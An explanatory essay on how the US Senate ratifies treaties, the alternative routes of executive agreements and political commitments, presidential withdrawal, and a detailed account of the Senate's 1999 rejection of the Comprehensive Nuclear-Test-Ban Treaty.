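# US Senate ratification politics and the credibility of American treaty commitments

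## How the United States enters and leaves international commitments

The US Constitution divides the power to make treaties between the president and the Senate. The president's officials negotiate a treaty, and the president or an envoy signs it. The Senate then votes on whether to give its advice and consent, which requires two-thirds of the senators present. The president can ratify the treaty, which formally binds the country, only if the Senate consents. Most American agreements with other governments skip this procedure. Presidents conclude them under an ordinary statute, on their own constitutional authority, or as political promises without legal force.

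A president who signs an agreement cannot promise other governments that the Senate will approve it or that a later president will keep it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton had signed three years earlier. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which Barack Obama's government had concluded without the Senate. Whether such failures come from the constitution, elections or dishonesty matters in practice to future partners, including any considering an agreement on artificial intelligence, because they can count Senate votes before signing but can do much less about an election four years away.

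### From signature to ratification

New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, passed through every stage. Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. According to the Senate's log, *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*, it reached the Senate on 13 May, and the Committee on Foreign Relations reported it back on 1 October with a draft resolution containing 10 conditions, 3 understandings and 13 declarations. The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. Obama signed the instrument of ratification in February 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February, when the two governments exchanged their instruments.

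A contested treaty took ten months, but the Senate can approve one much faster when senators agree. It received the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, the Western military alliance, on 11 July 2022 and approved them by 95 votes to 1 on 3 August, according to the 2022 edition of *Treaties with Floor Status Actions in the Current Congress*.

Senators can hold up a treaty by not acting on it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains, every treaty goes first to the Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or decline to act. The chairman controls the committee's agenda, so a hostile chairman can hold a treaty for years without a vote. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a two-year Congress ends, but stays with the committee. If the committee has reported it and the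 full Senate has not finished considering it, the treaty returns to the committee, which must report it again.

Once a treaty is on the Senate's calendar, the majority leader decides whether to call it up. Senators can then amend the treaty's text, though they usually agree to skip that stage. The final vote is on the resolution of ratification, the text by which the Senate gives its consent. Senators can attach reservations, understandings and declarations to the resolution by simple majority, but the resolution itself needs two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, it takes 67 to approve a treaty and 34 to block it.

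The full Senate has never voted on the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which governs navigation and the use of the seabed. President Clinton submitted it in 1994, but Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee the next year, held no hearings on it. Under later chairmen, the committee sent it to the full Senate in 2004 and again in 2007, the second time by a vote of 17 to 4. Neither Bill Frist, the Republican majority leader in 2004, nor his Democratic successor, Harry Reid, brought it to the floor. In 2012, 34 Republican senators declared that they would vote against it, enough to deny it the two-thirds majority it needed.

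A single senator can delay a treaty for a long time. The Senate clears minor treaties by unanimous consent, and an objection forces the majority leader to use days of floor time on a matter that few voters care about. At a December 2017 hearing, published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee as *The President, Congress, and Shared Authority Over International Accords* (2019), Senator Benjamin Cardin complained that one member's objection was holding up tax treaties that nearly everyone supported. That member, Rand Paul of Kentucky, disliked their provisions on sharing taxpayers' information. The Senate approved one of the treaties, a tax convention with Chile, by 95 to 2 in June 2023, thirteen years after it was signed.

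After the Senate approves a treaty, the president can ratify it only by accepting the Senate's conditions, and may drop it instead. If the Senate has changed the text, the treaty partner also has to agree to the change, which reopens the negotiation.

### Why two-thirds

Under the Articles of Confederation, the earlier constitution, Congress could make treaties but depended on the state legislatures to carry them out. In the 1783 peace treaty, Congress promised that British creditors could collect their debts, but many legislatures deliberately obstructed them, according to FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution*, which reprints the Library of Congress's commentary. With this failure in mind, the delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 made treaties the supreme law of the land, above state law. Because treaties could now override state law, it was more dangerous to let a bare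 majority approve them.

The two-thirds threshold came from the Articles of Confederation, which required nine of the thirteen states to approve a treaty. That rule had protected the South in 1786, when seven northern states voted to let the foreign secretary, John Jay, give up American navigation of the lower Mississippi for a generation in return for trade with Spain. Seven states were enough to change Jay's instructions but not to approve the treaty, so the bargain died. Southern delegates came to the Constitutional Convention wanting to keep that protection, and New Englanders wanted to protect their fisheries.

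An early draft of the Constitution gave the treaty power to the Senate alone, and the convention added the president only on 7 September, ten days before it adjourned. The convention rejected a proposal that treaties should take effect only once enacted as law. It also kept the two-thirds rule over the objection of James Wilson of Pennsylvania, who said it would let a minority control the will of the majority. Alexander Hamilton defended the result in *The Federalist*, the essays written to win support for ratification. He argued that foreign relations were too delicate to leave to an elected president alone, and that legislators should help make treaties because treaties would operate as law.

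The delegates to the Constitutional Convention had expected the Senate to advise on treaties as well as consent to them, but the advisory role failed almost at once. The Senate's page *Treaties* describes how George Washington came to the chamber in August 1789 to discuss a pending treaty and grew frustrated when the senators sent it to a committee. Presidents have since negotiated treaties first and sought the Senate's consent afterwards.

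The Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany and created the League of Nations, bore out James Wilson's objection on a large scale. President Woodrow Wilson brought the treaty to the Senate in person on 10 July 1919. Henry Cabot Lodge, the majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed to approve it with reservations, chiefly against any duty to defend other League members without a decision of Congress. The president told Democratic senators to vote against that version. On 19 November it failed by 39 votes to 55, and the treaty without reservations failed by 38 to 53. When the Senate voted again on 19 March 1920, 49 senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, which was a clear majority but seven votes short of two-thirds. Twenty-three of the 35 were Democrats, most of them following Wilson's instructions. Because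 the president who had negotiated the treaty helped to defeat it, it is hard to blame the defeat on the Constitution's two-thirds rule alone.

### Four routes to a commitment

In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but American usage is narrower. The Senate votes only on Article II treaties, named after the article of the Constitution that provides for them. All other binding agreements are called executive agreements, while political commitments are not legally binding.

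| Route | Who must agree in the United States | Binding in international law? | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Yes | In practice the president alone, under the treaty's withdrawal terms. Congress can override it in domestic law |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and majorities in both houses, by a statute passed before or after the negotiation | Yes | The president by notice to the partner, though lawyers dispute this for agreements Congress has approved by statute. Congress can repeal the statute |
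| Sole executive agreement | The president alone, within the president's constitutional powers | Yes | The president or any successor, subject to the agreement's terms |
| Political commitment | The president, or an agency acting for the president | No | Either government, at any time |

Presidents also make executive agreements, such as those settling the legal status of American troops in an allied country, under the authority of treaties the Senate has already approved. Such agreements raise few difficulties as long as the treaty does provide for them.

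Congressional-executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, have been a reliable alternative to treaties for trade. The North American Free Trade Agreement took effect this way, after both houses voted on the finished text. But Curtis Bradley, a law professor who testified at a 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, pointed out that Congress votes on the finished text of only a tiny fraction of these agreements. The great majority rest on a statute, sometimes decades old, that lets the executive make agreements on some subject, and Congress never sees them before they bind the country. Congressional authorisation therefore does not show a foreign partner that Congress recently considered the agreement or knew its terms.

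Sole executive agreements have a narrower legal basis. The Supreme Court has upheld their use to settle claims with foreign governments but has said little about how far the power extends beyond that. Presidents still use it widely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited only the president's own powers for some agreements, including a security agreement with Ukraine and the multilateral agreement that established the Board of Peace. The department always cites those powers for political commitments. Recent ones include the Islamabad memorandum with Iran, signed on 17 June 2026, and a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence.

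No general rule determines which route an agreement must take. The State Department decides case by case, weighing several factors, including the preference of Congress. Custom reserves some subjects for treaties, such as mutual defence, extradition, human rights and taxation. Arms control is restricted more firmly, by a statute that forbids the executive to accept militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons except by treaty or with authority from Congress. A president can avoid this restriction by making a political commitment instead, which is not legally binding.

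The available counts are rough, but they indicate that the Senate rarely rejects treaties outright. By 1999, it had approved 1,523 treaties and rejected 21, according to the National Archives' *Panama Canal Treaty*. It has since rejected at least one more, the convention on the rights of persons with disabilities, which failed in December 2012 with 61 votes for and 38 against. The low number of rejections should give treaty partners little reassurance, because most treaties that lack the support to pass never come to a vote. The number still pending is less certain. Legis1, a website on legislation, says only that there are dozens, and the committee's published list mixes pending treaties with ones approved long ago. One labour convention on that list has been pending since 1949.

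Executive agreements far outnumber treaties. An older Congressional Research Service estimate puts them at over 18,500 since 1789, more than 17,300 of them after 1939, and omits many minor ones. According to Bradley, over 90 per cent of binding American agreements in the eight decades before 2017 were not treaties. The imbalance has since grown. According to *International Commitments* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, the State Department reported 311 executive agreements and significant nonbinding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025. Judging by the dates in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties*, presidents sent the Senate three treaties in those eighteen months, and it approved none. As of August 2026, the newest treaty on the list was one on legal assistance with the United Arab Emirates, which the Senate received in January 2025.

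GAO does not give an exact breakdown of the 311 by route, but its random sample of 156 contained 101 binding agreements and 55 nonbinding instruments. The Congressional Research Service found that, for the binding ones, the State Department relied most often on statutes and least often on earlier treaties. These figures leave out classified agreements, and the reporting law exempts nonbinding instruments made under the authority of the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so the number of political commitments is higher by an unknown amount. Since 2023 the same law has required the State Department to publish the legal authority it claims for most agreements, which lets a foreign government look up the authority claimed for its own agreement with Washington. It may have to wait for that information, since nearly a third of the 311 reached Congress late.

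### What a signature binds, and what a treaty does at home

A treaty has limited legal effect between signature and ratification. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on treaties, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, and it is much weaker than a duty to comply. For example, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty that cuts tariffs over ten years need not cut any tariff, but it should not do something that would make the cuts pointless when they come due.

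The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 but has never ratified it, because the Senate has not acted on it. American governments nevertheless treat much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their general practice. They have also used its rule that a state's obligations from signing a treaty end once it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Clinton signed the statute of the International Criminal Court on December 31, 2000. In May 2002 the George W. Bush administration notified the United Nations in a single letter that the United States did not intend to become a party and so had no legal obligations from the signature.

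Ratifying a treaty binds the United States internationally but does not always change domestic law. In 1829, Chief Justice John Marshall distinguished between treaties that take effect on their own, which courts apply like statutes, and treaties that promise future government action, which courts cannot enforce until the legislature acts. Lawyers call the second kind non-self-executing. A treaty that requires spending always needs action by Congress, since only Congress can appropriate funds. As early as 1796, the House of Representatives debated whether it could refuse to fund a treaty with Britain that the Senate had already approved. It approved the money but also passed a resolution claiming the right to decide for itself in future cases.

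A president who wants to honour a ratified treaty may be unable to do so without Congress, as Mexico learned. The International Court of Justice found in 2004 that the United States had violated the treaty rights of Mexican prisoners by failing to tell them that they could contact their consulate. President Bush directed state courts to give effect to the judgment. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the judgment was not enforceable domestic law without an act of Congress, and that the president could not make it so by memorandum. Congress did not pass such an act, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

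Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law without repudiating it internationally. Treaties and federal statutes have equal rank, so when they conflict, the later one prevails. FindLaw quotes the Supreme Court as saying that when a statute breaches a treaty, the courts can give the injured country no redress, and the breach becomes a matter for diplomacy and possibly, in the end, war. Judges have often said that a later treaty also overrides an earlier statute, but scholars doubt whether any court has clearly applied the rule that way.

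### Leaving without Congress

The Constitution contains no procedure for leaving a treaty. Bradley found that Congress often took part in the decision in the nineteenth century. Since then, presidents have mostly acted alone.

The one serious test of whether a president can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's consent reached the Supreme Court in 1979. Jimmy Carter had recognised Beijing as the government of China and given the one year's notice required to withdraw from the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that a treaty made with the Senate's consent could not end without it. In *Goldwater v. Carter*, the Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority opinion. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question that courts should not decide. Lewis Powell thought the case was premature because Congress as a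 body had not yet confronted the president. The decision left Carter's withdrawal in place without holding that presidents have the power to withdraw, and later presidents have relied on the outcome.

Congress has since tried to protect particular treaties. A 2019 law required notice to Congress before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over Russia and the other parties. *The Senate’s treaty oversight has atrophied just as it’s needed most*, an April 2022 analysis in the congressional newspaper Roll Call, reports that the Trump administration left the treaty without meeting the law's terms and that Republican senators who had supported the requirement did not object. In December 2023 Congress went further for NATO, barring the president from leaving the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It is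 unclear whether that statute would bind a president who claimed sole power to withdraw, and after *Goldwater* it is not certain that a court would decide the question.

Marco Rubio, then a senator and since 2025 secretary of state, told Roll Call that non-treaty agreements were "very likely to vanish with the election of a new president", and contrasted them with NATO. This overstates the legal difference, since a new president can usually withdraw from a treaty too, by giving notice. The claim is stronger as a point about politics, because sixty-seven senators, some of them from the other party, have voted for a treaty, and a president who leaves it has to disown their votes as well. The size of that effect in practice is a statistical question that the constitutional text does not settle.

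### Unable, unwilling or insincere

The political scientist Robert Putnam supplied the standard vocabulary for this problem in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He described a negotiator as playing at two tables, one with foreign governments and the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups at home whose support the agreement needs. Putnam called the range of agreements that could win the necessary majority at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap. A higher threshold for approval makes the win-set smaller, so the American two-thirds rule makes agreement less likely than a simple majority would.

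A small win-set can also help a negotiator avoid making a concession, if the negotiator can credibly say that the legislature would never accept it. When the United States negotiated the return of the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. The warning was accurate, and each of the two Panama treaties won approval in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one more than required. But foreign negotiators know that a government has reason to give such warnings whether or not they are true.

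Putnam distinguished two ways a promise can fail. In voluntary defection, a government could keep its word but sees an advantage in breaking it. In involuntary defection, a negotiator is "unable to deliver on a promise because of failed ratification", where ratification means any approval the deal needs at home. Putnam's examples include the trade talks of the 1960s, in which the United States agreed to abolish a method of valuing certain imports that kept their tariffs high, but Congress never passed the necessary law.

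Putnam's main case shows the reverse. At the Bonn summit of 1978, Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which Congress had refused to do. Germany and Japan carried out their side of the deal more than six months before he acted, but he still kept the promise. Breaking it would have had serious consequences, and he could keep it by an administrative decision that needed no vote. Neither condition depends much on whether the promise was a treaty.

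Putnam's distinction between voluntary and involuntary defection needs refining for the United States, because the government that breaks a promise is often not the one that made it. Voluntary defection covers both cases where a later president rejects a sincere promise and cases where the government never meant to keep its promise. A partner will want to distinguish these from each other, as well as from involuntary defection, where a government cannot get its promise ratified. A failed commitment therefore has three possible explanations.

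**Institutional constraint** means that the government wants to make or keep a commitment but its own constitutional procedure prevents it from doing so. Putnam calls this involuntary defection. The sign of it is a president who makes political sacrifices to secure the commitment, such as submitting it to the Senate early or accepting unwelcome conditions in exchange for votes. Woodrow Wilson in 1920 is a doubtful case by that measure, because he told his own party to vote down a version of his treaty that had majority support.

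**Change of mind** means that a government able to keep a commitment decides not to, usually after an election. It tends to happen openly, and the sign of it is that the people who reverse the commitment said beforehand that they would. A partner who signs despite such an announcement has therefore been warned. In 2022, for example, 49 of the 50 Republican senators all but promised that the next Republican president would leave any renewed nuclear agreement with Iran.

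**Bad faith** means that a government makes a promise it does not intend to keep, or blames an institution for its own choice. On the second form, Putnam noted that outsiders may find it hard to tell a voluntary defection from an involuntary one when the negotiator has an interest in confusing them. Intentions are hard to observe, and the many people in a government may not share the same one. The most useful evidence is whether the government keeps the parts of the promise that need nobody else's consent. A president who blames the Senate's refusal while neglecting duties that the executive could carry out alone gives a partner good reason for suspicion. Carrying out those duties is weaker evidence of good faith, because a government that never meant to keep the more demanding parts of a bargain may still find it worthwhile to keep the easier ones.

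## The Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. An earlier treaty, from 1963, banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and a 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, the force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Kuchta (2001) explains in *A Closer Look* that under the CTBT a state promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion, to prevent any on territory it controls, and not to encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world and for inspections of suspicious sites. It has no end date, though a member can withdraw to protect its "supreme national interests".

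The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have all ratified it. They are the states that had nuclear power or research reactors and belonged to the conference that negotiated the text. The list includes the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and North Korea. By October 1999, 26 of the 44 had ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force.

Washington had already used the promise of a test ban to win a permanent extension, in 1995, of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up nuclear weapons. Many of those countries resented a treaty that let five powers keep their weapons and go on testing them. Thomas Graham, a former American ambassador, described the bargain at a press conference that the Arms Control Association published as *Damage Assessment*. In exchange for the extension, the nuclear powers agreed to complete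 a test ban by the end of 1996. Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the CTBT, on 24 September 1996.

### Two years in Helms's committee

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate a year later, in September 1997. Republicans held 55 of the 100 seats, and Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. In January 1998 Helms told the president he would hold no hearings on the CTBT until the administration had sent him the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and a set of amendments to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences. Helms thought the ABM Treaty left Americans exposed to attack, and a vote on the amendments would have given its opponents a chance to end the treaty.

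The administration never sent him either agreement. Daryl Kimball, who led a coalition lobbying for the CTBT, writes in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that officials planned to submit the ABM amendments once the Russian parliament had ratified START II, a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons, but the parliament did not act. Clinton asked for approval of the CTBT in his State of the Union addresses of 1998 and 1999. He did not appoint anyone to organise the search for votes, although he had done so for the enlargement of NATO. His impeachment trial and the war over Kosovo took up the first half of 1999.

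In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators signed a letter calling for hearings and for Senate action before a conference on the treaty in Vienna that October. Helms sarcastically suggested that Byron Dorgan, the Democrat leading the effort, write to the president and ask for the ABM and Kyoto agreements. On 8 September Dorgan threatened to hold up the Senate's other business until the treaty reached the floor.

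Two weeks later, Senate Democrats and Clinton's national security adviser, Sandy Berger, agreed to propose a non-binding resolution calling for a vote by the end of March 2000. They discussed whether Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, would instead call a vote at short notice, and thought it unlikely. They did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, had been quietly recruiting opponents of the treaty with help from James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary. Kyl later said he had 34 senators by 14 September, enough to block approval. By the end of the month he had 42.

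### The offer of a vote

Lott proposed on 30 September that the Senate vote on the treaty a week later, after ten hours of debate. The Democrats objected that this was too little time. In the Congressional Record's *Remarks by Senators on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), Helms said he was astonished that senators who had demanded a vote for months would not accept one. Lott and Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, agreed on a revised schedule the next day.

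Their deal was a unanimous consent agreement, which sets the terms of a Senate debate and takes effect only if no senator objects. According to the Congressional Record (1999) for 1 October, it took the treaty out of Helms's committee and allowed 14 hours of debate, beginning on 8 October, with a vote possible from 12 October. Each leader could propose one amendment to the resolution of ratification, with up to four hours' debate. The agreement barred all other amendments, reservations, conditions and understandings. This last restriction particularly hurt the treaty, because presidents usually win over doubtful senators by negotiating conditions with them, as Clinton had done for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997.

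Daschle called the procedure unfair and even dangerous, but he did not object. The Democrats had insisted on a vote, so refusing one would have been awkward. They also expected that if the Senate did not vote on the treaty in 1999, it would not do so until at least the middle of 2001. Joseph Biden, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, argued that if the treaty was going to fail, the world should at least know who was responsible. Some White House officials thought two weeks was far too little time to win over Republicans and urged the Democratic leaders to reject the offer.

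Both sides later produced figures on whether the Senate had given the treaty enough time. Daschle's list, in the Congressional Record (1999) for 13 October, shows 23 days of Foreign Relations Committee hearings for the 1988 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 19 for the first START treaty and 14 for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whereas the CTBT had one. Helms replied that the Senate had scheduled 22 hours of floor debate, more than for any other recent arms control treaty, and that other committees had held six hearings on the CTBT. He had earlier listed 14 hearings of his own committee at which the treaty came up, but their subjects included the State Department's budget, Iraq and India's nuclear tests. The floor debate was long enough by recent standards, but the treaty lacked time in the committee responsible for it, where senators normally question witnesses in detail and work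 out the conditions for their support.

### Why the Senate did not postpone

By 5 October senators in both parties could see that the treaty would lose, and Lott and Daschle began to discuss a postponement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, Lott's conditions were that Clinton ask for the delay and agree not to bring the treaty up again during his presidency.

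Clinton came close to meeting both. On 8 October he publicly asked for a delay, admitted that he did not have the votes and indicated that he would not mind waiting until after the 2000 election (Los Angeles Times, *Clinton Seeks Delay in Vote on Test-Ban Treaty Ahead of Sure Defeat*, 1999). That day the leaders of Britain, France and Germany published a joint appeal for ratification in the New York Times. Clinton put his request in writing on 11 October, but he would not give a written promise to leave the treaty alone for the rest of his term, because he wanted to be free to return to it if, for example, India or Pakistan resumed testing. Kimball (1999), in *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification*, adds that such a promise might have weakened the legal basis for observing the treaty as a signatory.

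On 12 October 1999, most senators asked the Senate's two leaders to postpone the final vote on the treaty until the next Congress, which would meet in 2001 (Warner, Lugar and colleagues, 1999, *Letter signed by 62 Senators requesting a delay on consideration*). The signatories were 38 Democrats and 24 Republicans, and some of them opposed the treaty. The letter states that John Warner and Richard Lugar would vote against it if the vote were held that day.

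Daschle offered his own pledge in place of the president's, promising not to seek a vote before 2001 unless extraordinary circumstances arose, and Lott tentatively accepted. But the schedule had been set by a unanimous consent agreement, which could be changed only by unanimous consent, so any senator could block a postponement. Helms, Kyl, James Inhofe, Paul Coverdell and Bob Smith told Lott they would. Smith said in a speech that a postponement would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty and blame the treaty's opponents for the delay.

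Helms and Inhofe also gave a legal reason for rejecting the treaty outright. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signing a treaty creates an interim duty, and Helms argued that the treaty would in effect bind the country unless it was explicitly rejected. Daschle answered that only the president could end a signatory's obligations. Senators who accepted Helms's reading could no longer settle for leaving the treaty in committee.

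On 12 October a handful of senators used the unanimity rule to block a deal to delay the vote. The next day, the majority that preferred to wait could still have avoided the vote without unanimous consent. Lott had interrupted the treaty debate to deal with a farm spending bill, and he needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. If five Republicans had joined the 45 Democrats, his motion would have failed on a tie. It passed by 55 votes to 45. Lott had made the motion a test of party loyalty, and all 24 Republicans who had asked for a delay the day before voted for it, including the four who supported the treaty.

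### Could the weapons be trusted without tests?

The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. It relied on stockpile stewardship, a programme costing about $4.5 billion a year that used inspections, computer simulation and laboratory experiments to check that the weapons would still work. The treaty's opponents argued that this could not replace testing forever. *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (Owens, 1999) noted that the average American warhead was 14 years old, with a design life of 20, and that its materials aged unpredictably. Proving that simulation worked would take at least another ten years. Schlesinger and five other former defense secretaries, who had all served Republican presidents, wrote to the Senate opposing the treaty.

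Lott cited a 1987 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. It found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing had revealed the problem in three-quarters of those cases. Kimball countered with a 1996 study by the three weapons laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of some 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. All but one of the defects revealed by tests were in weapons that had entered service before 1970 and had since been retired. Inspectors had found the rest of the 830 by taking weapons apart. The two sets of figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts designs and the second counts defects. A few faults discovered by testing could have affected a large share of the designs. Kimball's evidence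 is more relevant to the 1999 debate because it separates the weapons then in service from older ones.

On 7 October the directors of the three laboratories told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the success of stockpile stewardship. When Senator Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted Clinton's safeguards. In a joint statement the next day, they said they were confident that, on those terms, they could maintain the deterrent without testing. In the final debate, Barbara Boxer supported the treaty by quoting a similar statement the directors had made in February 1998. Inhofe quoted one director, Paul Robinson of Sandia, who had warned of an "intolerable disadvantage" if other countries secretly carried out small tests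 while the United States did none. Both quotations were genuine, and a senator who wanted certainty could reasonably find the directors' conditional support insufficient.

Clinton had announced six safeguards in August 1995 as conditions for joining a test ban. Five committed the United States to continue stockpile stewardship, keep its laboratories modern and well staffed, stay ready to resume testing, and improve both its ability to monitor the treaty and its intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes. Under the sixth, Safeguard F, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify a weapon type they considered critical. Daschle used his one amendment to write the safeguards into the resolution of ratification.

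### Small tests and a permanent ban

Supporters of the treaty, including Clinton's defense secretary, William Cohen, conceded that very small explosions could escape detection. Press reports suggested that the CIA could not tell whether Russia was conducting such tests at its Arctic site on Novaya Zemlya. A country can also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off inside a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The two sides disagreed about how much a country could learn from an undetected test. Robinson testified that tests below one kiloton could be useful for certain designs. Kimball argued that tests below a few hundred tons could not show whether a modern two-stage thermonuclear weapon worked. Cohen was confident that the United States could detect any testing programme large enough to undermine its deterrent, and noted that the treaty would add several hundred monitoring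 sites to the country's own systems.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, later examined both technical questions. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without testing if it kept paying for the necessary work and expertise. The panel also judged that a country could not be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even by trying to muffle the blast. A second panel reported in 2012 that the United States had become better at both maintaining its weapons and detecting foreign tests. It thought Russia and China were unlikely to be able to deploy really new kinds of strategic weapons without several larger tests, which the United States would probably detect.

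These findings favour the treaty's supporters on the stockpile, with the same condition about funding that the laboratory directors had attached. They also confirm the opponents' claim that some tests could go undetected, but undercut the inference that such tests would give a rival a decisive advantage. Senators had neither report in 1999, but they did have a 1995 study by the JASON group of scientific advisers, which had found that the United States could maintain its arsenal under a permanent ban.

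Technical reports could not settle whether a permanent ban was wise. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, had first recommended a postponement. When that failed, he wrote to Helms that he could not support a test ban of unlimited duration. He thought the right to withdraw "more theoretical than practical", because a government would hesitate more to leave a treaty with the whole world than one with a single partner. Owens made a similar argument about the ABM Treaty, which in his view still hampered American missile defence 27 years after ratification. The United States left that treaty in 2002, less than three years after he wrote. The withdrawal shows that a determined president could use such a right, but it does not refute Kissinger, because the ABM Treaty involved only one partner.

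### The vote and the two-thirds rule

The Senate rejected the treaty on the evening of 13 October by 51 votes to 48.

| | For | Against | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 44 | 0 | 1 |
| Republicans | 4 | 50 | 0 |
| Independent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 48 | 51 | 1 |

The four Republican supporters were John Chafee, James Jeffords, Gordon Smith and Arlen Specter. Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, answered "present", which counts as an abstention. The treaty fell 19 votes short of the 67 needed when all 100 senators vote, or 18 short of the 66 needed if Byrd is left out of the count.

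More senators voted against the CTBT than for it, so it would have lost even under a simple-majority rule. The Treaty of Versailles, by contrast, won a majority in its last Senate vote but not the required two-thirds.

But the two-thirds rule may have affected how senators behaved before the vote. Lott could safely offer a vote because he needed only 34 opponents, and Kyl had found them by the middle of September. Under a simple-majority rule, even the 42 opponents Kyl had at the end of the month would not have guaranteed the treaty's defeat. The final count may also understate the treaty's potential support, because wavering Republicans had little reason to defy their party once defeat was certain. Under a simple-majority rule, Byrd and one more Republican would have brought the treaty to 50 votes and allowed Vice President Al Gore to break the tie.

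A simple-majority rule would most likely have spared the treaty a public defeat without getting it ratified. Without a safe margin for defeating it, Lott would probably have left it in Helms's committee, where it had already sat for two years. Republicans controlled the Senate's agenda for almost all the time between Clinton's submission of the treaty and his departure from office in January 2001, and his successor, George W. Bush, opposed it. A congressional-executive agreement would have been no easier, since it would have required a majority in the House of Representatives, which Republicans also controlled.

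More time might have helped the treaty, but Clinton would have had to change many votes. Of the 24 Republicans who asked for a delay, 20 then voted against the treaty. Even with Byrd's vote, Clinton would have needed 18 of those 20, and two of them, Warner and Lugar, had substantial objections to the text. Kimball reports that before the vote, the treaty's supporters thought they had to win about 15 of 20 to 25 undecided senators. A few months of hearings and negotiation over conditions could have produced some of those votes, but few presidents persuade three-quarters of the undecided senators on a contested treaty.

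### Partisanship, mismanagement or judgement

Clinton blamed "partisan politics of the worst kind" for the defeat. Lott insisted that the vote was only about the substance of the treaty. The party split partly supports Clinton's account. Only four Republican senators supported the treaty, and all four had backed Lott on the procedural motion. Helms had held the treaty back for two years over agreements unrelated to testing. Many Republicans also committed themselves before the October hearings began. Kimball suggests that their distrust of Clinton after his impeachment mattered more than their views on nuclear testing.

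Party loyalty was at least as strong among Democrats. None of them voted against the treaty, and all 45 had called for prompt action on it before the Foreign Relations Committee had held a hearing devoted to it. They may still have considered the arguments before committing themselves, since the main ones were decades old.

Lugar's opposition is the best evidence that some opponents acted on conviction. He had sponsored the main American programme for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons and had long supported arms control treaties, but he thought the CTBT unverifiable and feared that it would prevent the country from keeping its weapons safe and reliable. He also complained that the debate was rushed and politicised, so his vote was not a defence of Lott's tactics. *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999), a report for the US government's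 news service, described the outcome as a blend of partisanship and deeply held conviction. That is fair for the Republicans as a group, but it does not show which motive decided the votes of the less committed.

Many senators who voted against the treaty did not want to resume testing. According to *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999), from the State Department's International Information Programs, opponents generally supported the existing halt to American tests and thought the Senate could approve some test ban in the future. They were willing to refrain from testing as long as the United States remained free to decide, but not to accept a permanent legal obligation. This position was consistent, and it would have been hard to satisfy by attaching conditions to the existing text.

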